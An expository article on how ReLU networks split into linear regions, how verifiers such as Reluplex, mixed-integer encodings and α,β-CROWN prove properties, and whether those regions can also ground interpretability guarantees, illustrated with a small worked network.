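# Can the linear regions used to verify neural networks also support guarantees about interpretations?

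## Linear regions and what a guarantee about a network says

A neural network is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Reading these numbers does not reveal what the network will do. Two research fields address this problem. In neural network verification, researchers try to prove statements about a network's outputs, for instance that an image classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of a photograph. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs by identifying internal parts and describing what each computes.

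Many neural networks contain simple units called ReLUs. A network made of these units divides its space of possible inputs into regions and computes a single linear function on each one. Verifiers, the programs that search for proofs about networks, rely on these regions because linear functions are easy to reason about exactly. Some interpretability researchers use the same regions to describe what a network does. The question is whether the two uses can be combined, so that an explanation of a network comes with a proof that the network behaves as explained.

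Explanations rarely come with such a proof. Researchers usually support them with examples, and an explanation that fits the examples may fail on nearby inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Earlier work had described both heads as detecting a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that tiny changes to the numbers representing the words would not change which word each head attends to most. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other.

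### How a ReLU network splits into linear pieces

A neuron takes a list of numbers v₁, …, vₚ, forms the weighted sum w₁v₁ + … + wₚvₚ + b, and passes the result through an activation function. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if its output is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

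Apart from the ReLUs, every step in such a network is an affine map, x ↦ Wx + b, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. (The "linear" in "linear region" is loose usage for affine.) A chain of affine maps is itself affine, so the network would be affine without its ReLUs. For any particular input, each ReLU either passes its number through unchanged (the neuron is on) or replaces it with zero (the neuron is off). The record of which neurons are on and which are off for an input is called the activation pattern. Some papers call it a "decision pattern", and Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call it a "spline code".

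Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network becomes affine. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the reason layer by layer. The sums that enter the first layer's ReLUs are A₁x + b₁, which is affine in x. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that the pattern marks as on and a 0 for each that it marks as off. The first layer's output is then D₁(A₁x + b₁), still affine in x. The second layer applies A₂ and b₂ to this and multiplies by its own matrix D₂, and the argument repeats. A network with two hidden layers computes

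f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and with D₁ and D₂ held constant this is one affine map, whose matrix is the product A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁.

The same steps show that the region is convex. Each neuron's incoming sum is an affine function g(x) as long as the earlier neurons keep their states. The neuron is on when g(x) > 0 and off when g(x) ≤ 0, so each state restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two inputs and a hyperplane when there are more. The region is the set of points on the correct side of finitely many such boundaries, so it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Geometers call such a set a polyhedron, or a polytope if it is bounded, but most of the literature on networks uses "polytope" for both.

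Not every conceivable pattern occurs. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) give a network with two ReLUs and therefore four conceivable patterns, but one pattern would need x + y to be both at least 0 and at most −1, so the network has only three regions. Realistic networks still have far too many regions to list, and even counting them is hard. Stargalla and colleagues proved that no algorithm can count the regions in polynomial time, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

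### A network with four hidden neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

- v₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- v₂₁ = ReLU(0.5v₁₁ − 0.2v₁₂) and v₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5v₁₁ + 0.1v₁₂)
- y₁ = v₂₁ − v₂₂ and y₂ = v₂₂ − v₂₁

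The network assigns an input to class 1 if y₁ > y₂ and to class 2 if y₂ > y₁. The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ cut the plane into four wedges, one for each pattern of the first layer.

In the (on, off) case, v₁₁ is on and v₁₂ is off, so v₁₁ equals x₁ − x₂, which is positive, and v₁₂ is 0. The sum entering v₂₁ is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is also positive, so v₂₁ is on. The sum entering v₂₂ is the negative of that, so v₂₂ is off. Hence y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −y₁, and y₁ > y₂ for every input in the wedge. Fixing v₁₁ on and v₁₂ off therefore determines both the states of the other two neurons and the class.

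With (off, on), only v₁₂ feeds the second layer. v₂₁ receives a negative sum and v₂₂ a positive one, so the network assigns every input with this pattern to class 2. With (off, off), the first layer passes nothing on, so both outputs are 0 and the two classes tie.

The pattern (on, on) does not determine the class. The input (1, 0) gives v₁₁ = v₁₂ = 1, then v₂₁ = 0.3 and v₂₂ = 0, so y₁ = 0.3 and the class is 1. The input (4, 3) gives v₁₁ = 1 and v₁₂ = 7, then v₂₁ = 0 and v₂₂ = 0.2, so y₁ = −0.2 and the class is 2. In this wedge, the sums entering the second layer are 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ and −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, and their signs divide the wedge into three pieces.

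| First layer | Second layer | Inputs | y₁ (y₂ is its negative) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | on, off | x₂ < x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1 |
| off, on | off, on | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ > −x₁ | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | 2 |
| off, off | off, off | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0 | tie |
| on, on | on, off | −x₁ < x₂ < 3x₁/7 | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | 1 |
| on, on | off, off | x₁ > 0 and 3x₁/7 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2x₁/3 | 0 | tie |
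| on, on | off, on | 2x₁/3 < x₂ < x₁ | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 2 |

Six of the sixteen conceivable activation patterns occur. Whether that makes six linear regions depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Some group inputs by activation pattern, while others group them by the function the network computes, in which case the two tie regions can merge, leaving five. Below, a linear region means the set of inputs that share one full pattern, because that set is always convex.

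A partial pattern may not describe a convex set. Gopinath and colleagues proved that a pattern describes a convex set if, for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that one. The pattern (on, off) on the first layer meets this condition. The pattern (off, off) on the second layer alone leaves the first-layer neurons unfixed, and it covers two separate wedges. The inputs (−1, 0) and (2, 1) both have this pattern, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), switches v₂₂ on. A pattern on a deeper layer alone therefore describes a union of convex pieces. It can group more inputs together, but its shape is harder to describe in terms of the inputs.

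### Specifications, soundness and completeness

"If the first-layer pattern is (on, off), then y₁ > y₂" is an example of a specification, a precise statement that for every input in some set, the output satisfies some condition. Programmers call the requirement on the input the precondition and the requirement on the output the postcondition. A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the specification.

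The most common precondition is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given one. Distance here often means the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes the ball a square or a cube. In the example network, we can ask for which ε the whole ball around the input (1, 0) stays in class 1. As long as the ball lies inside the region on the table's fourth line, the margin y₁ − y₂ equals 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂. Its smallest value over the ball is 0.6 − 2ε, at the corner (1 − ε, ε), so the specification holds for every ε below 0.3. At ε = 0.5 it fails, because the ball then contains (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to class 2. The calculation is short because a single region contains the ball. When a ball crosses many regions, verifiers have to split the problem into cases or replace the ReLUs with looser linear bounds.

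A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if it settles every question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. In practice many verifiers give up completeness for speed, and their "unknown" means only that the proof attempt failed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual competition awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gave none for an "unknown" or a timeout, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer.

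Even a sound proof concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the result of a longer sum can depend on the order of its terms. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested. They were designed to mislead, but rounding can also affect ordinary borderline cases. In the example above, a ball with ε exactly 0.3 has a corner where the two outputs tie, so rounding could change the verdict. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same statement could both count as correct. Under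 the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance no longer overrides another tool's proof.

### Three meanings of "interpretability guarantee"

The phrase covers three kinds of theorem, which differ in what they compare.

In one, the explanation implies the output over a whole set of inputs. Gopinath and colleagues use an activation pattern this way, as a precondition that serves as a "formal explanation" of the prediction. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead states the explanation in terms of the inputs. It computes abductive explanations, each a subset of the input features such that, if these keep their actual values, the output condition holds however the other features vary within the ball. In the small network, at input (1, 0) with ε = 0.5, fixing x₂ at 0 gives y₁ = 0.3x₁. This is positive for every x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the class is always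 1. If x₁ is fixed at 1 instead, x₂ can reach 0.5, which produces a tie, so the guarantee fails. The value of x₂ is therefore a sufficient reason for the class within this ball, but the value of x₁ is not. The theorem does not describe how the network gets from x₂ to the class.

A circuit guarantee does concern the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, according to a researcher or algorithm, produces a particular behaviour. To test it alone, one sets the components outside it to chosen values, which is called patching. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) ask for a proof that the patched circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a union of balls. In the example network, the circuit that keeps v₁₁ and v₂₁ and patches v₁₂ and v₂₂ to zero matches the full network exactly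 on the (on, off) wedge, because the two patched neurons are off there anyway. At (1, 0), the circuit outputs y₁ = 0.5 and the full network outputs 0.3. At (4, 3), the circuit again outputs 0.5 but the full network outputs −0.2, and the two disagree about the class. A claim that a circuit is faithful therefore has little content unless it specifies the set of inputs.

The set of inputs can also be a finite list instead of a ball, and the comparison can cover only part of the output. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks a circuit from a modified language model against a short symbolic program on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and compares only the choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

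Large language models can rarely be analyzed this directly, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a replacement model, a sparser network that imitates part of the original and has only a few units, called features, active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the numbers passing through some point in the model, while a transcoder reproduces what one layer does to them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) define a guarantee for transcoders that requires the layer's output and the transcoder's output to differ by at most δ for every internal state in a given set. The transcoder counts as faithful if δ is small enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that without such a bound, findings from a transcoder apply to the original model only as far as the two agree.

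Several results with similar names prove something else. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a certificate for sparse autoencoders that bounds the model's expected loss. Because that is an average, the replacement could still go badly wrong on individual inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovery method returns the same circuit after limited edits to its dataset, but that circuit could still misdescribe the network.

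None of these theorems proves that a human label for a feature is right. A specification needs a set and a condition in mathematical terms. For the neuron v₁₁, the label "x₁ exceeds x₂" is such a condition, and it is provably correct. Labels in language models are words like "pathogen", which nobody has defined in terms of the model's inputs. According to Ladner and Althoff, the usual way to produce them is to have another language model summarise the inputs that activate a feature. They also cite work in which replacement models trained on networks with random weights received labels that scored about as well as those for trained networks. A small δ shows that the replacement's computation is close to the model's, but people or machines must still judge what to call the features. It also does not show that the list of features is complete, since a replacement with too few features may have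 none for the unsafe behaviour an auditor is looking for.

Researchers who want to combine explanation and proof disagree about how to do it. Some use a linear region or a partial activation pattern for both, which is close to the proposal by Black and colleagues that polytopes should be the basic units of interpretation. Others want verifiers to certify circuits and replacement models, and a third group holds that understanding a network should shorten proofs about it or replace them. Researchers also dispute whether regions match concepts that people recognise, whether the methods can scale to large networks, how far they apply to models with attention and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SwiGLU, and how much a guarantee that covers only some inputs contributes to safety.

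## How verifiers use the linear pieces of a network

On a single linear region, the margin y₁ − y₂ is affine, so a claim such as y₁ > y₂ is easy to check. The region is a polyhedron, so finding the smallest margin on it is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the smallest margin is positive, the claim holds on the whole region. But most useful claims cover many regions, and verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid solving a separate linear program for each region.

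### Visiting the regions one by one

Some methods visit every region. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) describes an algorithm that starts from any input, runs the network and records the activation pattern. The pattern gives one linear inequality per neuron, and the algorithm uses small linear programs to remove the many that follow from the others. Each remaining inequality defines a face that the region shares with a neighbouring region. To find the neighbour's pattern, the algorithm flips every neuron that switches at that face, and there may be more than one. In the example network, crossing the line x₁ = x₂ out of the (off, off) wedge switches on both v₁₁ and v₂₁. The algorithm then repeats these steps from the neighbour until it finds no new regions.

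The result is a complete table of the network, like the six-line table for the example. Verifiers can use it to answer many further questions, but computing it can take a long time. Vincent and Schwager applied the method to a network that models a camera-guided aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network has only two inputs, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, but it has 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours.

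Other algorithms list regions in a different order. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) starts from on/off assignments instead of inputs and searches a tree of them. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024), Drammis, Berwick and colleagues work through the network layer by layer. The first layer's boundaries cut the input space into cells, the second layer's boundaries cut each cell again, and so on. Different processors can handle different cells, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of cells. A method that lists every region can hardly do better, so the main obstacle is the number of regions.

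That number depends heavily on how many inputs the network has. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses a classical formula: N hyperplanes divide an n-dimensional space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the maximum is 5,051 regions with two inputs, about 79 million with five, and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with 100 or more. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the computation needed to check every region grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed, but exponentially with the number of inputs.

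### Reluplex and the on/off split

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a verifier can often prove or disprove a claim without fixing most of the neurons as active or inactive. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its incoming sum and its output, and the weights become linear equations between these variables. The user adds the opposite of the claim as a constraint, so any solution is a counterexample.

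The simplex method starts from values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets the variables for a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their sum as its output. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm first sets every variable to 0, which makes the output too small. It raises the output to 0.5 and raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 as well, so that the sum stays correct. The first neuron's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU relation, so the algorithm raises that input to 0.5. It then raises x to 0.5 to match, which lowers the second neuron's input to −0.5, consistent with that neuron's output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5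 is a solution, and the algorithm found it without splitting the problem into on and off cases.

Sometimes repairs keep undoing each other. If Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and another where it is off. In each case that ReLU is linear. If a case leads to a contradiction, the algorithm abandons it and tries the other. Splitting on all n neurons could produce 2ⁿ cases, but each split tightens the bounds on other variables, which may determine whether more neurons are on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the state of all the others.

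They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. One desired property is that when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (low scores are good in this system). Reluplex proved the property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 1.5 million splits in total, or 37,000 per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of 300 neurons. The longest chain of nested splits averaged 47. So even at its deepest, the search typically made explicit choices for less than a sixth of the neurons, and the fixed neurons formed a partial pattern.

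With so few inputs, visiting regions can still be faster. Vincent and Schwager checked another ACAS Xu property on four of the networks. Their method took 20 and 32 seconds on the two networks that satisfy the property, while Reluplex took 231 and 366. On the two that violate it, their method stopped at the first unsafe region, after 0.01 seconds. Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest, although *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

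### The mixed-integer encoding

The choice between on and off can also be a variable in the problem. Suppose a neuron's incoming sum z lies somewhere between −1 and 2, and let v be its output. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU with a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ 2a, v ≤ z + 1 − a.

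If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force v to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force v to equal z. The numbers 2 and 1 come from the bounds on z. For a general lower bound l and upper bound u, the last two inequalities become v ≤ ua and v ≤ z − l(1 − a). General-purpose software for mixed-integer programs, which combine whole-number and continuous variables, can search for a counterexample.

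By 2017, Katz and colleagues had already tried a commercial solver of this kind, Gurobi, on eight simple ACAS Xu problems. It solved three within about a second but timed out after four hours on the five that required case splits. Tjeng and colleagues made the approach work by computing good bounds on z first. If the bounds show that z cannot be negative anywhere in the perturbation ball, the neuron is on throughout, and if they show that z cannot be positive, it is off throughout. Only neurons whose bounds lie on both sides of zero need a switch. To compute the bounds, the program first applies a fast, crude method to each neuron and uses a slower, more precise one only where the neuron's state is still unclear.

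They tested this on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist small changes to its inputs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, only 121 neurons were undecided on average. The solver explored no cases for at least half the test images, and a mean of 1.9 cases per image. A second network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided neurons and took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first. The quality of the bounds had an even larger effect. When the researchers replaced l and u with one symmetric bound, −M and M, the time on the first network rose to more than an hour.

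### Linear relaxation

Mixed-integer solvers first relax the problem by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. The two upper limits on v are 2a and z + 1 − a, so v can be largest when they are equal. This happens at a = (z + 1)/3, where v can reach (2/3)(z + 1). Together with v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, this limit describes a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The ReLU's graph forms its two lower sides. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but v can be as large as 2/3.

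A relaxation has only linear constraints, so the verifier does not have to split the problem into cases. It is also sound, because the triangle contains every point that the ReLU can produce, so any claim that holds for the relaxed network also holds for the real one. However, the relaxed network can have counterexamples that the real one does not, and then the result is inconclusive.

Modern verifiers rarely hand the relaxed problem to a linear-programming solver, because that is slow for large networks. They use bound propagation, which passes bounds through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Take the claim y₁ > y₂ in the example network for x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 0.8]. The first-layer sums satisfy

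- x₁ − x₂ in [1.2, 4], so v₁₁ is on
- x₁ + x₂ in [1, 3.8], so v₁₂ is on

The sum entering v₂₂ is at most −0.5 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 3.8 = −0.22, so v₂₂ is off and the margin y₁ − y₂ equals 2v₂₁. The sum entering v₂₁ is at least 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 3.8 = −0.16. These bounds allow v₂₁ to be 0, so the lower bound on the margin is 0 and the proof fails.

The claim is true, but interval arithmetic could not prove it because it combined the lowest value of v₁₁, which requires x₁ = 2, with the highest value of v₁₂, which requires x₁ = 3. No single input gives both. A verifier can avoid this mistake by tracking each neuron's value as an expression in the inputs instead of only a numerical range. Both first-layer neurons are on, so the sum entering v₂₁ is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂) = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. Its smallest value in the box is 0.04, at the corner (2, 0.8), so v₂₁ is on. The margin is therefore 0.6x₁ −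 1.4x₂, which is at least 0.08 throughout the box, and this proves the claim.

CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, does this for whole networks. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method starts with the output and works backwards, rewriting the margin in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the inputs remain. At an undecided neuron, it replaces the ReLU with a straight line. For an upper bound it uses the top side of the triangle, and for a lower bound it uses a line v ≥ αz. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. If it stops adjusting them early, the bound may be loose but is still valid. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

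### Branch and bound

Now let x₂ range over [−3, 0.8]. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 3.8], so v₁₂ is undecided, while v₁₁ is still on and v₂₂ still off. The verifier needs a lower bound on the sum entering v₂₁, which is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2v₁₂. Since v₁₂ has a negative coefficient, the verifier uses the upper line, v₁₂ ≤ (3.8/4.8)(x₁ + x₂ + 1). At the corner (2, 0.8), this line allows v₁₂ to be about 3.01, though its true value is 2.8. The resulting lower bound is −0.0017, so the verifier again cannot rule out that v₂₁ is 0, and the proof fails.

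Splitting on v₁₂ solves the problem:

- If v₁₂ is on, the margin is 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂ as before, and it is at least 0.08.
- If v₁₂ is off, it contributes nothing. The margin is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the claim holds on the wider box.

The second bound is valid but loose, because it is the minimum over the whole box. If v₁₂ is off, then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which excludes the corner (2, 0.8). Earlier bound-propagation methods could not use this kind of constraint. Wang and colleagues added it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to build a constraint into the function being minimised. Here, the verifier minimises (x₁ − x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂) over the box for some β ≥ 0. Wherever v₁₂ is off, the added term is zero or negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the margin. With β = 0 the bound is 1.2. With β = 1 the expression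 becomes 2x₁ and the bound rises to 4, the true minimum. If a case contains no inputs, the bound can grow without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case.

Branch and bound repeats these steps. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a case and computes a bound. If the bound is positive, the case is finished. Otherwise the verifier chooses an undecided neuron, splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the claim is proved. With β included, the procedure is complete, because once every undecided neuron has been split, no relaxation is left and the bounds are exact. In the worst case, the verifier therefore visits regions one by one, although the aim is to stop much earlier in practice.

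This is the method behind α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of this kind, whose name refers to the slopes α and the multipliers β. It outperforms earlier tools largely because its bounds take little computation. On a benchmark of small colour photographs, Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older one that solves a linear program for every case. On one network, the older method examined about 1,000 cases per problem, took 39 minutes on average and reached the one-hour limit on 36% of problems. The new method examined about 208,000 cases per problem, took two minutes on average and timed out on 3% of problems. On a deeper network, it needed 41 cases on average.

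Researchers could instead make the relaxation tighter. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the mixed-integer encoding loses information because it links the switch to a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum. In the wider box, the tightest convex relaxation that treats x₁ and x₂ separately allows v₁₂ to be at most 2.8 at the corner (2, 0.8), which would prove the claim without a split. But tighter relaxations can take longer to compute. On a small convolutional digit classifier, Wang and colleagues verified 72.7% of images in an average of 7 seconds each, while PRIMA, a verifier that relies on tighter relaxations, verified 59.8% in 42 seconds each. At most 73.2% could have been verified, because an attack had found counterexamples for the rest.

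Newer work tries to skip some of the cases in the search. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the search trees that α,β-CROWN produces and found that, along most branches, the bound rises steadily as the verifier fixes more neurons. Their method therefore fixes several neurons at once and uses the rate of increase to estimate where the bound will become positive. The better of their two versions reduced the average running time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network.

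### What a finished proof contains

These verifiers are fast because they can prove a claim about many regions without examining any of them separately. The example network shows what this means for someone who wants to read the proof. Let x₁ range over [2, 3] again, but x₂ over [−3, 0.7]. The neuron v₁₂ is still undecided, but now the relaxation is tight enough to work without a split. It shows that the margin is never less than

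0.685x₁ − 1.315x₂ − 0.315 (rounded),

which is at least 0.13 everywhere in the box. This one expression covers two linear regions. In one of them the true margin is 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂, and in the other it is x₁ − x₂. The expression in the proof matches neither. It lies below both, which is all the proof requires, and it does not reveal that there are two regions or where they meet.

Larger proofs contain some information about activation patterns. If the verifier had to split, each finished case comes with a partial pattern made up of the neurons fixed along the way. These patterns may be hard to interpret, since the usual rules choose the next neuron by how much it improves the bound, regardless of whether it means anything to a person. The preliminary bounds are more informative. In the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, these bounds fixed more than 97% of the neurons across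 the whole perturbation ball, which proved a long partial pattern shared by every input in the ball. The remaining 121 neurons could still combine in up to 2¹²¹ ways, and the verifier does not need to determine which combinations occur.

A proof of robustness therefore does not automatically provide an explanation in terms of regions. Someone who wants both can start with a region or partial pattern that seems meaningful, then use a verifier to prove what the network does on it.

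## The view that one region can carry both the explanation and the proof

On a single linear region, the coefficients of a ReLU network's affine function show exactly how the output depends on each input, and the smallest margin over the region determines whether the predicted class is the same throughout. We can therefore use one formula both to explain the network on that region and to prove something about it. Several research groups have built methods on this fact, and the methods differ mainly in how much of the activation pattern they fix. Fixing the full pattern gives an exact formula, but often for very few inputs, and fixing only part of it can cover many more inputs but usually means that no single formula holds for all of them.

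### Exact formulas for full patterns

At the input (1, 0), the example network's margin y₁ − y₂ is 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂, and this formula holds wherever x₂ lies between −x₁ and 3x₁/7. The coefficients explain the classification, and the region's boundaries explain why this formula applies rather than a neighbouring region's. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that produces explanations of this kind.

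Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on random variations of an input. They used two small networks, one that separates pictures of ankle boots from bags and one that separates coats from pullovers. On 600 test images per task, LIME's models often made different predictions from the network, especially for coats and pullovers. OpenBox's predictions always match the network's because it uses the network's own formula. Its explanations were also more consistent than LIME's. For about half the images, the most similar other image received an identical explanation because both lay in the same region.

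These networks had only ten hidden neurons each, and Chu and colleagues counted 78 activation patterns in one and 23 in the other. Even at this size, an exact formula was not always readable. For coats and pullovers, the coefficients formed a cluttered picture. Retraining the network with constraints that favour few, non-negative weights produced a clearer picture, which highlighted collars and shoulders. Test accuracy barely changed, from 86.8% to 86.7%.

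The linear regions also help with attribution, which divides an output among the inputs. The integrated gradients method follows a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each input's contribution along the way. Programs usually approximate this sum by sampling points on the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, instead find every point where the line enters a new region, a computation they call ExactLine.

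Take the line from (1, 0) to (4, 3) in the example network. It leaves class 1 a quarter of the way along, crosses a tie region, and enters class 2 two thirds of the way along. The gradient of y₁ is constant on each piece, so the contributions are

- x₁: 3 × (0.3 × 1/4 + 0 × 5/12 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.625
- x₂: 3 × (−0.7 × 1/4 + 0 × 5/12 − 0.6 × 1/3) = −1.125

They add up to −0.5, which is exactly the change in y₁ from 0.3 to −0.2. A program that sampled only the midpoint would have found a gradient of zero and attributed none of the change to either input. The crossing points can also be used to prove which class the network assigns at every point on the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine for both purposes. They computed exact decision boundaries for an ACAS Xu network and found that the usual sampling gave integrated gradients with relative errors of 25% to 45%. Their later tool SyReNN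 extends the computation from lines to planes.

To cover an area with many inputs, a program has to visit every region in it. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a search similar to Vincent and Schwager's. For deeper networks it works layer by layer, because neighbouring regions that share their first-layer pattern also share the formulas for the second layer's boundaries. Xu and colleagues proved that the search finds every region of a network with one hidden layer. In the worst case it checks all 2ᴹ patterns of M neurons, so they recommend limiting it to a small area near real data.

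Such a search can prove statements that are also useful explanations. One example is monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers (or never raises) the output. Xu and colleagues mention it as prior knowledge that a model may have to satisfy. In the example network's six-line table, the coefficient of x₂ in y₁ is zero or negative on every line. Since the network is continuous, this proves that raising x₂ never raises y₁, whatever the input. No such rule holds for x₁, whose coefficient is −0.1 in one region and positive in three others. The rule for x₂ explains the network's behavior and is proven for all inputs, which is the best that combining explanation and proof could offer. But the proof depends on a complete list of regions, which is infeasible to obtain for most networks.

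### Partial patterns as preconditions

Gopinath and colleagues observed that a full pattern may hold for only one input and a few near-copies of it, so their method, now called Prophecy, looks for partial patterns that still guarantee the output. It distinguishes input properties, which fix some neurons and all the neurons that feed into them, from layer properties, which fix neurons in only one layer.

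An input property always describes a convex set. A layer property may not, because an input satisfies it by satisfying any one of a list of input properties, one for each on/off pattern of the earlier neurons. A layer property can therefore group inputs that look different but that the network processes the same way from that layer on.

Prophecy finds input properties by greedy relaxation. It takes one input, records its full pattern, and removes as much of the pattern as a verifier allows. For the input (1, −1), the pattern is (on, off) in both layers of the example network, and the class is 1.

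1. The procedure frees the second layer. The verifier confirms that every input with the remaining pattern still belongs to class 1.
2. It frees the first layer as well. The claim fails, so the first layer matters, and the procedure tests that layer's neurons one at a time.
3. Freeing v₁₁ lets in the (off, off) wedge, where the classes tie. Freeing v₁₂ lets in inputs such as (4, 3), which belongs to class 2. Both neurons have to stay.

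The result is the first-layer pattern (on, off). The number of calls to the verifier is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer. No neuron can be removed from the final pattern, but a quite different pattern with fewer neurons might exist. Finding the smallest one could require checking exponentially many patterns.

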